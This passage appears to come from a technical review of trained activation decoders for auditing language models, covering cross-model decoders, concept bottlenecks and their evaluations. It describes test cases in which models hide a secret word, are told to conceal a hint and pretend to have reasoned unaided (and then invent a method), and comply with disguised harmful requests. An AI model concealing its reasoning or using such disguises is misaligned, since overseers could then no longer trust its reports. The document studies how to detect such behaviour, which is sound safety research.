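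(1/*Nd*) · Σᵢ ‖*Wx*ᵢ + *b* − *y*ᵢ‖²,

while both language models stay frozen. The pairing is easy if the models divide text into tokens in the same way, as those in *SAEVerbalizer* do.

A map of this kind can carry over only what the two models have in common. Both surely have a direction for gold, so the map should preserve it even when gold is the target's secret word and nothing would lead the decoder to represent it in that context. But if the target represents something that has no counterpart in the decoder, preserving it doesn't reduce the error, so the map may lose it. This limitation matters to an auditor looking for something unusual in a model.

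### An early decoder from another model

One of the first trained decoders was a different model from its target. Two months before LatentQA first appeared, Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024), in *Meta-Models*, used Microsoft's small model Phi-2 to read activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They inserted the activations at placeholder tokens, as later systems do, and trained Phi-2 to answer yes-or-no questions about sentiment, emotion and language. They then asked it whether the target model was lying, a task it had not been trained on.

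Training on sentiment alone raised accuracy from about 20% to 75%. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would give about 50%. The untrained model presumably scored lower because its output was often neither "yes" nor "no", so some of the improvement may reflect a better answer format. Adding training data about emotions and languages lowered accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing.

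Each result is an average of only two runs. Phi-2's vectors are shorter than Llama's, yet Costarelli and colleagues describe no map between them. The results suggest that a decoder can read another model's hidden states, but without a Llama decoder for comparison, they don't show how much the mismatch reduced performance.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

Li, Guo and colleagues made that comparison. Their "privileged access hypothesis" is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of the field.

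In their main experiment, several decoders learned from the same labelled examples to describe SAE features of the target, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then tested them on held-out features, ordinary activations, and differences between two activations. The last two kinds were not in the training data. The first column of results gives the judge's comparison of each description with the existing label. For the other two columns, a separate model used the description to predict where in a text the vector would be active, and the score is 100 times the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

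| Decoder | Held-out features | Ordinary activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map starts random | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Untrained copy (SelfIE, best of five scales) | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

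Qwen3-8B, a different model from the target, did only moderately worse than the target itself on SAE features, the kind of vector it had trained on. On ordinary activations it scored less than half as much as the target, and even the untrained copy of the target did far better. Qwen3-8B had learned to describe SAE features without learning to read the target's activations in general.

The target model also needed less training data. With 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the full set), it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66%. This could be reason enough to use the target model as the decoder when labels are expensive.

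These results support starting from a model compatible with the target more than they support using a copy of the target. Llama-3-8B, a slightly older relative, did as well as the target itself. Fitting a map before training made the 70B model's score on ordinary activations 2.7 times as high, even though it was still a different model from the target. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one can explain the other.

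Some of the remaining gap may come from poor maps. The 70B model's map started out random and could change only through low-rank updates during training, which is a serious handicap. Qwen3-8B's map also started out random, although its vectors have the same length as Llama's, and Li, Guo and colleagues report no version of it with a fitted map. The comparison therefore shows that a foreign decoder needs a good map, but it probably overstates how much worse such a decoder would do with one.

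In a smaller replication with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57 as the decoder, the target itself scored 43, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34. A closely related model that follows instructions better can evidently be a better decoder than an exact copy of the target.

### An advantage that doesn't come from activations

Li, Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict what a target would do. In one task, the target, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: B". The decoder had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. After training, Qwen3-8B as the decoder was exactly right in 83% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 58%. Before training, the Qwen3-8B decoder was exactly right in 9%.

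The decoder received only text in this task, so a mismatch between residual streams can't explain the gap of 25 percentage points. The gap more likely arises because a copy tends to know the same facts and make the same mistakes as its target, so it can predict the target's answer by answering the question itself.

In another task, the decoder predicted how replacing some of the target's activations with those from a different prompt would change the target's output. The scores were 64% for Qwen3-8B and 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both kinds of advantage could contribute, since the decoder received the replaced activation as well as the text. A copy's success at predicting behaviour is useful, but it doesn't show that the copy read the prediction from the target's internal states.

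### Sharing one decoder among several targets

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports the strongest results for a decoder that is not a copy of the target model. Its main decoder is Qwen3-4B, and its targets include Llama, Gemma and Yi models. A trained network converts each activation into several soft tokens for the decoder. The first training stage updates this network so that the frozen decoder can reconstruct the source text. The second stage trains the network and a LoRA adapter together on about 950,000 questions and answers. All source texts are at most 64 tokens long, and the decoder's activation input comes from a single activation.

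The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording with a reference answer and BERTScore measures similarity in meaning. Higher is better for both.

| Decoder | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, same method | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LatentQA method | 0.285 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, activation-oracle method | 0.273 | 0.362 |

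The foreign decoder came close to the copy at half its size, and the 14B version did slightly better than the copy. Larger decoders generally helped. (The paper's text describes an 8B decoder as worse than the 4B one on every measure of the answers, but the published figures put it ahead on three of four and practically level on the last.)

Different tests may explain why this result seems to contradict the poor results of Qwen3-8B in the previous experiment. The questions in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* are about the source text, such as a person's profession or the gist of a passage, and the training includes practice in text inversion. The test questions also resemble the training questions, whereas Li, Guo and colleagues saw the largest gap on kinds of vectors that were missing from training. A foreign decoder with plenty of data can apparently recover a text about as well as a copy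 can. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports no results on tasks such as Taboo, so we don't know whether such a decoder could find a secret that isn't in the text.

### When a separate decoder is worth the trouble

The most practical reason to use a smaller decoder is that it takes less compute. A decoder that starts as a copy of a very large target is just as large, and it has to be run for every question. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the two stages of training took 14.3 GPU-hours per pass through the data with a 4B decoder, and 33.6 with a 12B target that decoded itself. The validation loss was 0.059 higher with the smaller decoder. The GPU-hours exclude producing the activations, which the researchers had saved in advance.

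A separate decoder is also partly reusable. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B fully on one target, froze its LoRA adapter, and trained only a new conversion network for the next target. ROUGE-L fell from 0.274 to 0.257 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and rose slightly, from 0.254 to 0.260, when Qwen3-4B itself was the new target. The skill of answering questions about activations therefore carries over quite well, but each target and layer still needs its own conversion network. In the standard version, this network had about 241 million trained parameters, more than the LoRA adapter of an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B.

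An auditor with one target of moderate size has little to gain from a decoder that isn't a copy of the target. A copy needs less training data and no map between the two models' hidden states, and its trained weights fit in an adapter.

For a fine-tuned target, it is usually best to build the decoder from the original model rather than an exact copy of the target. Suppose an auditor built a decoder from a Taboo model that had been trained to hint at "gold" without saying it. The decoder's own weights would encode "gold", so a correct answer might come from them rather than from the activations. The decoder might also have inherited the tendency never to state the word. The original model has neither problem, and fine-tuning usually changes a model's directions so little that the original can still read the target's activations, as it did in the audits by Karvonen and colleagues.

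## How does a sparse concept bottleneck between model and decoder work?

Most trained decoders receive the whole activation, or at least its full direction, and a user can't tell which part of it led to an answer. In Huang and colleagues' predictive concept decoder, an encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, and passes on only the 16 that best match each activation.

The idea comes from concept bottleneck models. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built one that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. One network, *g*, turns an x-ray *x* into ten clinical ratings, such as the severity of bone spurs. A smaller network, *f*, computes the grade from these ratings alone, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). If the model rates an artefact as a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that rating and get a new grade.

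Koh and colleagues relied on radiologists to label every concept in the training data. Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model, so Huang and colleagues let training find them, then used an automated pipeline to write descriptions for all 32,768. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), which extracts unnamed concepts from image models, gives labelling by hand as its main limitation because hand labelling doesn't scale to large numbers of concepts.

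The x-ray model also differs in where its bottleneck sits, because its own predictions depend on the concepts. So do those of the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which computes its output from a sum of concept contributions. Huang and colleagues leave the target model unchanged and run their encoder on a copy of its activations. Removing a concept from the list can therefore change the decoder's answer, but it does not affect the target model.

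### From an activation to a list of concepts

At each token, the encoder computes

*a*′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · *a* + *b*).

- *a* is the target model's activation at that token, a vector of *d* numbers.
- W_enc is a matrix with *m* rows and *d* columns. Each row is the direction of one concept, and multiplying the matrix by *a* gives each concept a score, the dot product of its direction with *a*.
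- *b* holds one number per concept, which raises or lowers that concept's score for every activation.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the others to zero.
- W_emb is a matrix with *d* rows and *m* columns. Each column is the vector that represents one concept in the decoder's input. The encoder multiplies the columns by the remaining scores and adds them up.
- *a*′ is the resulting vector, again with *d* numbers, which the program injects at a placeholder token instead of *a*.

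A small example has activations with two entries, a dictionary of four concepts, *k* = 1 and *b* = 0. The table gives the scores for two activations.

| Concept | Direction | Score for *a* = (2, 3) | Score for *a* = (3, 2.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 3 | 2.25 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −2 | −3 |

Concept 3 has the highest score in both cases, so TopK returns (0, 0, 3.6, 0). At the start of training, W_emb is the transpose of W_enc, so each concept's column in W_emb equals its row in W_enc. The encoder therefore returns 3.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88) for both activations, and the decoder cannot distinguish them. A bias of 1 for concept 2 would have changed the first result by raising that concept's score to 4.

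Training then changes both matrices independently. If the third column of W_emb became (−1, 2), the encoder would return (−3.6, 7.2), which does not resemble either activation. This is allowed because *a*′ only has to be useful to the decoder.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues used *d* = 4,096, *m* = 32,768 and *k* = 16. They read activations from layer 15 and wrote the results at layer 0. The two matrices contain

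2 × 32,768 × 4,096 = 268,435,456

weights, or about 268 million. That is more than the 175 million in the LoRA adapter of an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B, and the predictive concept decoder has an adapter of its own as well.

### How much information gets through

There are 2¹⁵ concepts, so naming one of them takes 15 bits, and naming 16 in order takes 240. The order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(16!), or about 44 bits. Naming the active concepts therefore takes

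log₂(32,768 choose 16) ≈ 240 − 44 = 196 bits per token.

The decoder also receives the 16 strengths. If each takes 16 bits, the total is about 450 bits. The raw activation has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at the same precision, roughly 145 times as much.

The bottleneck can carry less information than an activation, but still enough to encode several tokens of text. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes 17 bits, and 196 bits could in principle identify eleven. This is an upper limit, since most combinations of concepts will never occur together. Even so, the bottleneck's limited capacity does not rule out text inversion by itself. Some of the learned concepts also respond to particular words, such as "jeans" and "denim", or "purse" and "handbag".

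A set of concepts doesn't record how the concepts relate to each other. If the target model represents at some token that a patient distrusts a doctor, a list with concepts for patients, doctors and distrust would equally fit a doctor who distrusts a patient. Huang and colleagues use an encoder with a single linear layer that treats each token separately, although the decoder can still compare the lists from different positions. They suggest that future encoders could represent relations between concepts, or could be transformers that combine several tokens.

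### What each half is not given

The encoder never receives the question. If it did, training could teach it to work out the answer and signal that answer to the decoder through an arbitrary concept. For example, the concept for "jeans" could mean that the target model believes the user is a woman. The list would then mislead readers about what the activation contained. Without the question, the encoder has to produce one list that serves for any question.

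The decoder never receives the raw activation, because it could then ignore the list of concepts. Koh and colleagues describe the same problem in models that use concepts alongside the original input. The input can affect the prediction without passing through the concepts, so changing a concept may not have its full effect.

According to *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a companion post to the paper, the bottleneck is meant to keep the decoder's answers grounded in the target model's representations. The encoder limits what the decoder can learn about a particular prompt, but the grounding is only partial because the decoder is an eight-billion-parameter language model and can fill gaps with plausible guesses.

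The bottleneck doesn't guarantee readable concepts. Training rewards the encoder for helping the decoder, which Huang and colleagues call a "(very rough) proxy for the human". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary gives every possible activation its own entry. It could rebuild each activation perfectly from a single active entry, but the dictionary would have no structure and explain nothing. A short list of active concepts is easier to inspect than 4,096 numbers, but only a separate test can show whether the concepts mean anything to a person.

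### Learning concepts from web text

Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and the decoder together on web text. They cut each passage into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each. The target model processes the prefix and the middle, and the encoder converts the 16 activations from the middle into 16 vectors. The decoder receives these vectors, followed by the suffix, and has to predict each suffix token from what comes before it. The loss is

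*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*′₁, …, *a*′₁₆),

where *s*ₜ is the suffix token at position *t*, and *t* runs from 1 to 16. The gradient passes back through the decoder into the encoder, so every prediction error adjusts both.

The decoder doesn't receive the text of the prefix or the middle. Information from the prefix can reach the decoder only if attention has carried it into the middle's activations and the encoder has passed it on. Training therefore favors an encoder that represents the context as well as the current word.

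The loss compares the decoder's predictions with the actual text, not with the target model's predictions, so a concept that helps predict web text lowers the loss even if the target model doesn't use it. Huang and colleagues expected better results from matching the target model's probabilities, but the interpretability of the concepts seemed to level off earlier, so they kept the actual text. Bauer and colleagues objected to a similar task for activation oracles because predicting how a text continues mostly requires knowing what came before, and this objection applies here too.

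The second stage freezes the encoder and trains only the decoder's adapter to answer questions about the target model's assumptions about its user. Half of the training sequences are still web text, to reduce forgetting. Freezing the encoder keeps the concepts' meanings fixed, so their descriptions remain valid however the decoder changes.

### Dead concepts

Many concepts stopped being active in long training runs. In the run with 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the dictionary died, meaning that roughly 10,000 concepts no longer reached the top 16 for any token. TopK contributes to this because it sets the score of every concept outside the top 16 to zero, so those concepts don't affect the prediction and receive no gradient from the loss. Once a concept falls outside the top 16 for every kind of activation, ordinary training can't improve it.

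SAEs have the same problem. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead entries without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million entries by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, because Gao and colleagues count an entry as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, while Huang and colleagues do so after one million. The shorter limit makes a rare but healthy concept more likely to count as dead.

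The predictive concept decoder also starts with transposed matrices, but this wasn't enough on its own. Huang and colleagues tried two other remedies, and neither worked. They gave every concept direction the same length before choosing the top 16, because longer directions tend to produce higher scores. They also borrowed a method from earlier work on SAEs, starting with thousands of active concepts and reducing the number to 16 over the first tenth of training.

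They solved most of the problem with an auxiliary loss of their own. For each activation *a*, the program takes the *n* inactive concepts whose directions *w*ᵢ have the largest dot products with *a*, and adds

*L*_aux = −(*ε*/*n*) · Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *a*

to the training loss. The sum runs over those *n* concepts, and *ε* sets the strength of the push. Huang and colleagues used *n* = 500 and *ε* = 0.0001, and report that the exact values mattered little. Minimising this loss increases the dot products. With plain gradient descent, each step adds a small multiple of *a* to each of the chosen directions.

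In the earlier example, suppose that concept 1 is dead and that each step adds 0.1 · *a* to its direction, with *a* = (2, 3). Real steps are far smaller. The direction moves from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0.3) and then to (1.4, 0.6), and the concept's score rises from 2 to 3.3 and then to 4.6. Concept 1 now scores higher than concept 3, which scores 3.6, so it becomes active. It then no longer receives the push, and the main loss can adjust it.

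With this loss, over 90% of concepts stayed active in the run with 72 million tokens. But the loss only makes a dead concept resemble activations it was already close to, and doesn't direct it towards anything the dictionary lacks.

Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss trains the dead entries to supply what the live ones miss. The dead entries produce a reconstruction *ê* of the error *e*, which is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction, and training minimises ‖*e* − *ê*‖². *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) still uses a version of this loss to bring dead entries back into use in dictionaries that span several layers. Huang and colleagues didn't try the auxiliary loss because it would have needed twice as many passes through the decoder. In an SAE, the decoder is a single matrix, so an extra pass takes little compute, but here the decoder is a complete language model.

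Reviving the concepts also improved the interpretability measures described below. Without the auxiliary loss, the average quality of the concepts stopped rising and their coverage fell between 36 and 72 million tokens, whereas both kept improving with it. Part of the gain in average quality may come from having fewer dead concepts, which tend to score badly. Huang and colleagues average over a random sample of the dictionary, so fewer dead concepts would raise the average even if the live ones were no better.

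### How the concepts compare with SAE features

An SAE can have almost the same encoder as a predictive concept decoder, but differs mainly in what it is trained to predict. A standard SAE minimises ‖*a* − *a*′‖², the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, so every part of the activation counts in proportion to its size, whether or not the model uses it.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed a different training objective to address this. They replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and minimise the change in its output probabilities, measured by KL divergence. In GPT-2 small, a standard SAE needed about 69 active features per token to preserve the model's performance as well as an SAE trained on KL divergence did with about 28.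 Much of what the standard SAE preserved evidently had little effect on the output.

Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on the same web text to find out how their own objective affects the concepts.

| Encoder | What it learns to predict | Position of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive concept decoder | The actual text, through a trained decoder | Suffix |
| Standard SAE | The activation | Middle |
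| KL SAE, current tokens | The target model's output probabilities | Middle |
| KL SAE, future tokens | The target model's output probabilities | Suffix |

The concept dictionary was evaluated for quality and coverage. For quality, a model described each of 400 randomly chosen concepts using the passages that activated it most. A second model then used the description to predict where the concept would be active in new passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For coverage, the test was how accurately a threshold on the best single concept could separate two values of a user attribute, such as marital status. The coverage test includes only one kind of information, and a dictionary that represents an attribute well across several concepts could still score poorly.

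With fewer than 36 million training tokens, the predictive concept decoder did better than standard SAEs at both 16 and 50 active concepts. With more data, the SAE overtook it at 50 active concepts, while the two methods scaled about equally well at 16. An auditor who wants to read only 16 concepts per token therefore loses little by using the predictive concept decoder's dictionary, but one who can read 50 should probably prefer a standard SAE.

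Another test used directions with a known meaning. Huang and colleagues made vectors for 58 concepts, such as oceans or trumpets, by subtracting the activations of an unrelated passage from those of a passage about the concept. GPT-5-mini then judged whether the descriptions of the 16 dictionary entries closest to each vector fitted the concept. The predictive concept decoder's dictionary had an entry about the sea for oceans and one about cowbells for xylophones, which counts as related, but for betrayal it had one about the features of websites.

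Both dictionaries reliably contained at least one related entry, but the best SAE had more entries that directly matched the concept. Huang and colleagues concede that standard SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying a model's activations. The test may favour the SAE somewhat, since each vector is a direction in the target model's activations, which an SAE is trained to reconstruct.

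### Why the concepts stop improving

Huang and colleagues trained the encoder on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens. They place the plateau at about 72 million tokens in one passage, past 100 million in another, and between 72 and 144 million in a third. They did no run between 72 and 144 million, so the results show only that the last doubling brought little improvement. They used the encoder trained on 72 million tokens for all later experiments.

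The KL SAEs, which were meant to reveal the cause of the plateau, also levelled off, and their coverage fell as the data increased. Neither version has a trained decoder, and one predicts only at the current tokens. The predictive concept decoder has a trained decoder and predicts beyond the current tokens, but neither feature is needed to produce a plateau. The methods that level off all learn from predictions of text, while the standard SAE learns from the activation itself.

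Huang and colleagues suggest that predicting text may be too easy to teach the encoder enough. For example, after "The capital of France is", a model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". Once the encoder preserves that prediction, little error remains to correct, although the activation may also contain information about the author's tone or the type of document. An SAE must keep learning to represent this information too, because omitting it increases the reconstruction error.

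The hypothesis fits most of the results, including the small benefit that KL SAEs got from a longer list. The trial with the target model's probabilities is harder to explain. A full set of probabilities contains more information than the one token that came next, yet using it seemed to make the plateau come earlier. If both findings hold, the problem is more likely to be that the task is too easy than that each example contains too little information.

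Two other explanations remain open. The standard SAE pulled ahead only with 50 active concepts, so part of its advantage comes from the longer list. Huang and colleagues found no clear benefit from a longer list in their system, but they describe these trials as preliminary, and the ones in their appendix stopped at 18 million tokens, well before the plateau. The dictionary may also be too small. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries take more data to finish training, so a larger one might have kept improving for longer. However, the SAE with 50 active concepts kept improving, presumably with a dictionary of the same size. Huang and colleagues report no trials with other sizes.

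The plateau is in how well people can interpret the concepts, which may not match how useful the concepts are to the decoder. The decoder's prediction loss fell steadily during training. The standard SAE's dictionary was easier for people to interpret, but a decoder trained with that SAE as its frozen encoder answered questions poorly.

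## Does the concept bottleneck cost accuracy, and does it make answers checkable?

A predictive concept decoder receives only 16 concepts per token, so it should answer some questions worse than a decoder that receives the whole activation. To measure this loss in accuracy, Huang and colleagues also trained a LatentQA decoder, which receives raw activations. Both decoders are copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an adapter, trained on the same web text and the same questions about users. The bottleneck is the only intended difference, so the comparison is cleaner than most between published decoders.

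### Assumptions about the user

Huang and colleagues trained the decoders on 78 of the 80 user attributes in SynthSys and tested them on the other two, gender and age. The question about gender, for instance, has four options. The predictive concept decoder did worse than LatentQA after little training on web text, but the two were about level from 36 million tokens onwards.

A tie on this test doesn't show that the bottleneck preserves much detail, because choosing among four options takes only two bits of information, while the active concepts can in principle carry about 196 bits per token. Text inversion would also be enough to answer some of the questions. In one example, the system message states that the user is a woman, and attention could carry traces of that statement into the hidden states for the user's words.

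On the same test, the decoder with the best SAE as its frozen encoder did poorly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the encoder has to be trained together with the decoder. The result is puzzling because an SAE's output approximates the raw activation, which LatentQA uses successfully. Perhaps the SAE lost the information needed to answer the questions. If the user's gender makes up only a small part of an activation, losing it adds little to the SAE's reconstruction error.

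### Harmful requests in disguise

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally refuses to explain how to do something dangerous, but disguising the request sometimes gets an answer. Huang and colleagues combined 50 harmful actions with three kinds of disguise. For each combination, they sampled responses until GPT-5-mini judged that Llama had complied, and they dropped the few that produced no compliant response in ten attempts. The decoders received activations only from the request and were asked what the assistant was thinking about. GPT-5-mini counted an answer as showing awareness only if it named the full harmful action.

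The results depended heavily on the disguise. With one disguise, the predictive concept decoder named the action in 50% of its answers, while LatentQA and all the prompting baselines stayed below 30%. Each disguise had about 50 requests, with five answers to each. Even if the five answers always agreed, the standard error of the 50% would be about seven percentage points, so the lead is probably real. With the most complicated disguise, removing the bottleneck at test time more than tripled the decoder's score. The activations evidently contained the information, but the top 16 concepts passed on too little of it.

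All these scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried three wordings of the question and, for each method and disguise, reported the one with the highest awareness. The term "awareness" is also too strong for what the test measures. The request contains the harmful action in some form, so a decoder could name the action by recovering the text. A high score also doesn't show that the decoder foresaw the target's compliance, because if a request failed on the first attempt and succeeded on the second, the same activations preceded both responses.

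For the prompting baselines, Huang and colleagues asked Llama what it had been thinking about, either within the conversation or by giving it a transcript. Llama sometimes refused to discuss the harmful response if they included it, and sometimes answered the disguised request again if they left the response out. These baselines could therefore fail even when Llama had recognised the topic.

A trained decoder may also refuse less often. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a March 2026 post by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, reports a test of an activation oracle on censored facts. The oracle produced answers more readily without activations, which suggested to them that its training had partly removed the model's refusals. LatentQA is the fairer comparison because both decoders learned from the same data.

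### Secret hints

In another test, the target model, Llama, had to name a specific prime number, from the 9,950th to the 9,999th, which it couldn't do unaided. Huang and colleagues then added a hint that contained the answer, called it a top-secret shortcut, and told the model to pretend it had worked out the answer itself. The decoders received activations from this message and had to say whether the assistant was using a shortcut. Each system answered each of the 50 questions ten times.

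LatentQA did better on this task than the predictive concept decoder with 16 concepts. The predictive concept decoder came first only after the researchers removed its bottleneck, and LatentQA was a close second. The 16-concept version revealed the hint at a notable rate only after training on 72 million tokens. Only the version without a bottleneck outperformed LatentQA on this task, although Huang and colleagues write that their decoders do so consistently.

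The decoders easily beat the prompting baseline, in which Llama tended to make up a clever calculation method. But the hint had instructed Llama to hide the shortcut, so its denials may reflect obedience rather than a lack of self-knowledge. The decoders had no such instruction. Their answers also look like text inversion. One answer from the predictive concept decoder repeats the advice to pretend, and one from LatentQA gives the number in the hint as 104693, a prime of the right size.

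A separate model given the transcript would probably have found the hint too. Huang and colleagues tested this baseline on harmful requests but not on hints. They also don't report a false alarm rate, which is how often the decoders generate claims that the assistant is using a shortcut when the prompt contains no hint.

### Injected concepts

In the last test, the user's message is just "Hi," so recovering the prompt doesn't help. The researchers added one of the 58 concept vectors from the previous section to the target's activations and asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts. They adapted the test from a 2025 experiment by Lindsey, in which Claude Opus 4 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time.

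The predictive concept decoder named the injected concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama, although it wasn't trained on altered activations. The 16-concept version improved with more training and eventually matched the version without a bottleneck. This test gives better evidence that the decoder reads activations than the tests above, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

The judge was fairly lenient. It accepted an answer about music theory as directly relevant to trumpets because it listed trumpets along with guitars and drums. Some answers failed completely, such as one that described a virtual assistant when the injected concept was a dog. An injected topic is also unusually easy to express as a list of concepts, since it is one strong direction with a simple name. A hidden instruction or a chain of reasoning would be harder to express that way.

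| Test | 16 concepts compared with LatentQA | Effect of removing the bottleneck at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and age (SynthSys) | Level from 36 million training tokens | Better at 18 million tokens, worse at 36 and 72 million |
| Harmful requests | 50% against less than 30% with one disguise | More than triple the score with another disguise |
| Secret hints | Worse | Best result of any system |
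| Injected concepts | Much better | Little difference after 72 million tokens |

### Changing the bottleneck after training

Huang and colleagues trained the main decoder with 16 active concepts, then also tested it with 32, with 64 and without a bottleneck. All three changes put the decoder outside its training conditions. With 32 concepts, the encoder adds up twice as many columns of W_emb at each token, so the decoder receives a mixture unlike any it has learned to use. To remove the bottleneck, the researchers drop the TopK step and the bias and replace both matrices with the identity, which gives

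*a*′ = *a*,

so the decoder receives the raw activation for the first time.

This could easily have failed, because training can move the columns of W_emb far from their original directions, and a decoder trained on the new vectors would then probably misinterpret raw activations. The decoder still worked, which suggests that the columns stayed fairly close to their original directions, though Huang and colleagues don't report how close.

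On harmful requests, awareness was higher with 32 concepts than with 16, but sometimes lower with 64. The researchers attribute the drop to the unfamiliar input. Adding concepts gives the decoder more information in a less familiar form, so these tests probably understate how well it could perform after some training with more concepts.

On SynthSys, removing the bottleneck helped after 18 million tokens and hurt from 36 million onwards. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder had learned to pass on more of the relevant information. But the decoder may also have come to depend more on the encoder's output, which would make raw activations harder for it to use even if the encoder had not improved.

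With its bottleneck removed, the predictive concept decoder did substantially better than LatentQA on harmful requests, much better on injected concepts and slightly better on hints. This is surprising because the two decoders then have the same architecture and learned from the same data, and LatentQA's training on raw activations should give it an advantage. Training through a bottleneck therefore seems to improve a decoder even when it later runs without one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck forces the decoder to attend to finer-grained concepts.

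Any method that withholds part of the input might have the same effect. For instance, randomly blanking out entries of an activation during training also prevents a network from relying too heavily on a few of them. Training LatentQA this way would show whether the learned concepts matter, but Huang and colleagues report no such control. They also don't describe repeated training runs, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

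An auditor could still use the result by asking each question with and without the bottleneck. If a hint appears only in the answer without the bottleneck, the top 16 concepts may have missed something. But the auditor can't trace that answer to a list of concepts, which the bottleneck was meant to allow.

### Tracing a refusal to legal concerns

Huang and colleagues argue that users can audit the decoder because each answer depends on a small set of concepts, all of which have written descriptions. The set is small only for a single token, which has 16 active entries. A ten-token request has 160 and a 200-token request has 3,200, although many will be repeats.

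The first case study concerns refusals. Llama consistently refused 50 openly harmful requests, typically citing the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?", it mentioned legal liability about half the time. They then looked for support among the active concepts. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the strongest concepts covered full stops, legal or formal contexts, responsibility and references to future events.

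How much this supports the decoder's answer depends on how often the same concept is active when the model has no legal concern. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × *p*(active | legal concern) / *p*(active | no legal concern).

Suppose the prior probability of a legal concern is 50%, and the concept is active in 96% of cases with one. If the concept is also active in 90% of cases without a legal concern, seeing it active raises the probability only to 52%. If it is active in just 5% of those cases, the probability rises to 95%. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the concept is active on harmless requests, but its description includes full stops, which suggests that it may be active very often.

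The concept's presence also doesn't explain why only some of the decoder's answers mentioned liability, though its strength might. If the decoder gave one answer per request, about 25 answers mentioned liability and 25 didn't. The concept was missing in only two cases, so it was active in at least 23 of the cases in each group.

Most of the requests were also for help with crimes, so a concept for legal matters could be active because of the topic, whatever the reason for the refusal. And the list doesn't record how concepts relate to each other, so it can't show whether the responsibility is the user's or the assistant's.

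Huang and colleagues reply that the concept descriptions and the decoder's answers come from different processes, so agreement between the two is independent evidence that the target represents legal concerns. This is only partly convincing, because although an automated pipeline wrote the descriptions without using the decoder's answers, the decoder produces its answers from those same concepts. If the encoder activates a legal concept for a poor reason, the concept list and the answer will both be wrong in the same way. The agreement helps explain where the decoder got its answer, but it is much weaker evidence of why Llama refused.

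The decoder might also give this answer without using the activations. The question lists "itself" as one of two options, and a language model asked why an AI system might worry about itself could easily answer with liability. Jakkli and colleagues raised a similar objection to their own test, because the oracle was a fine-tuned copy of the target and already had the censored facts in its weights. Asking the same question with no activations, or with activations from harmless requests, would show how much of the 50% comes from the decoder alone.

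Two further experiments would test the explanation directly. An auditor could delete the legal concept from the list and see whether the decoder stops mentioning liability. The auditor could then weaken the same direction in the target's activations and see whether Llama's refusals change. Huang and colleagues report neither experiment. They concede that it is hard to design an experiment that shows why a refusal occurred, and they call these applications speculative.

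### Why the model says 9.11 is greater than 9.9

The second case study has better support. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often gets decimal comparisons wrong, for example by calling 9.11 greater than 9.9. This would make sense if it treated the numbers partly as dates, because 11 September comes after 9 September. Huang and colleagues gave the target model such comparisons and asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active over 90% of the time.

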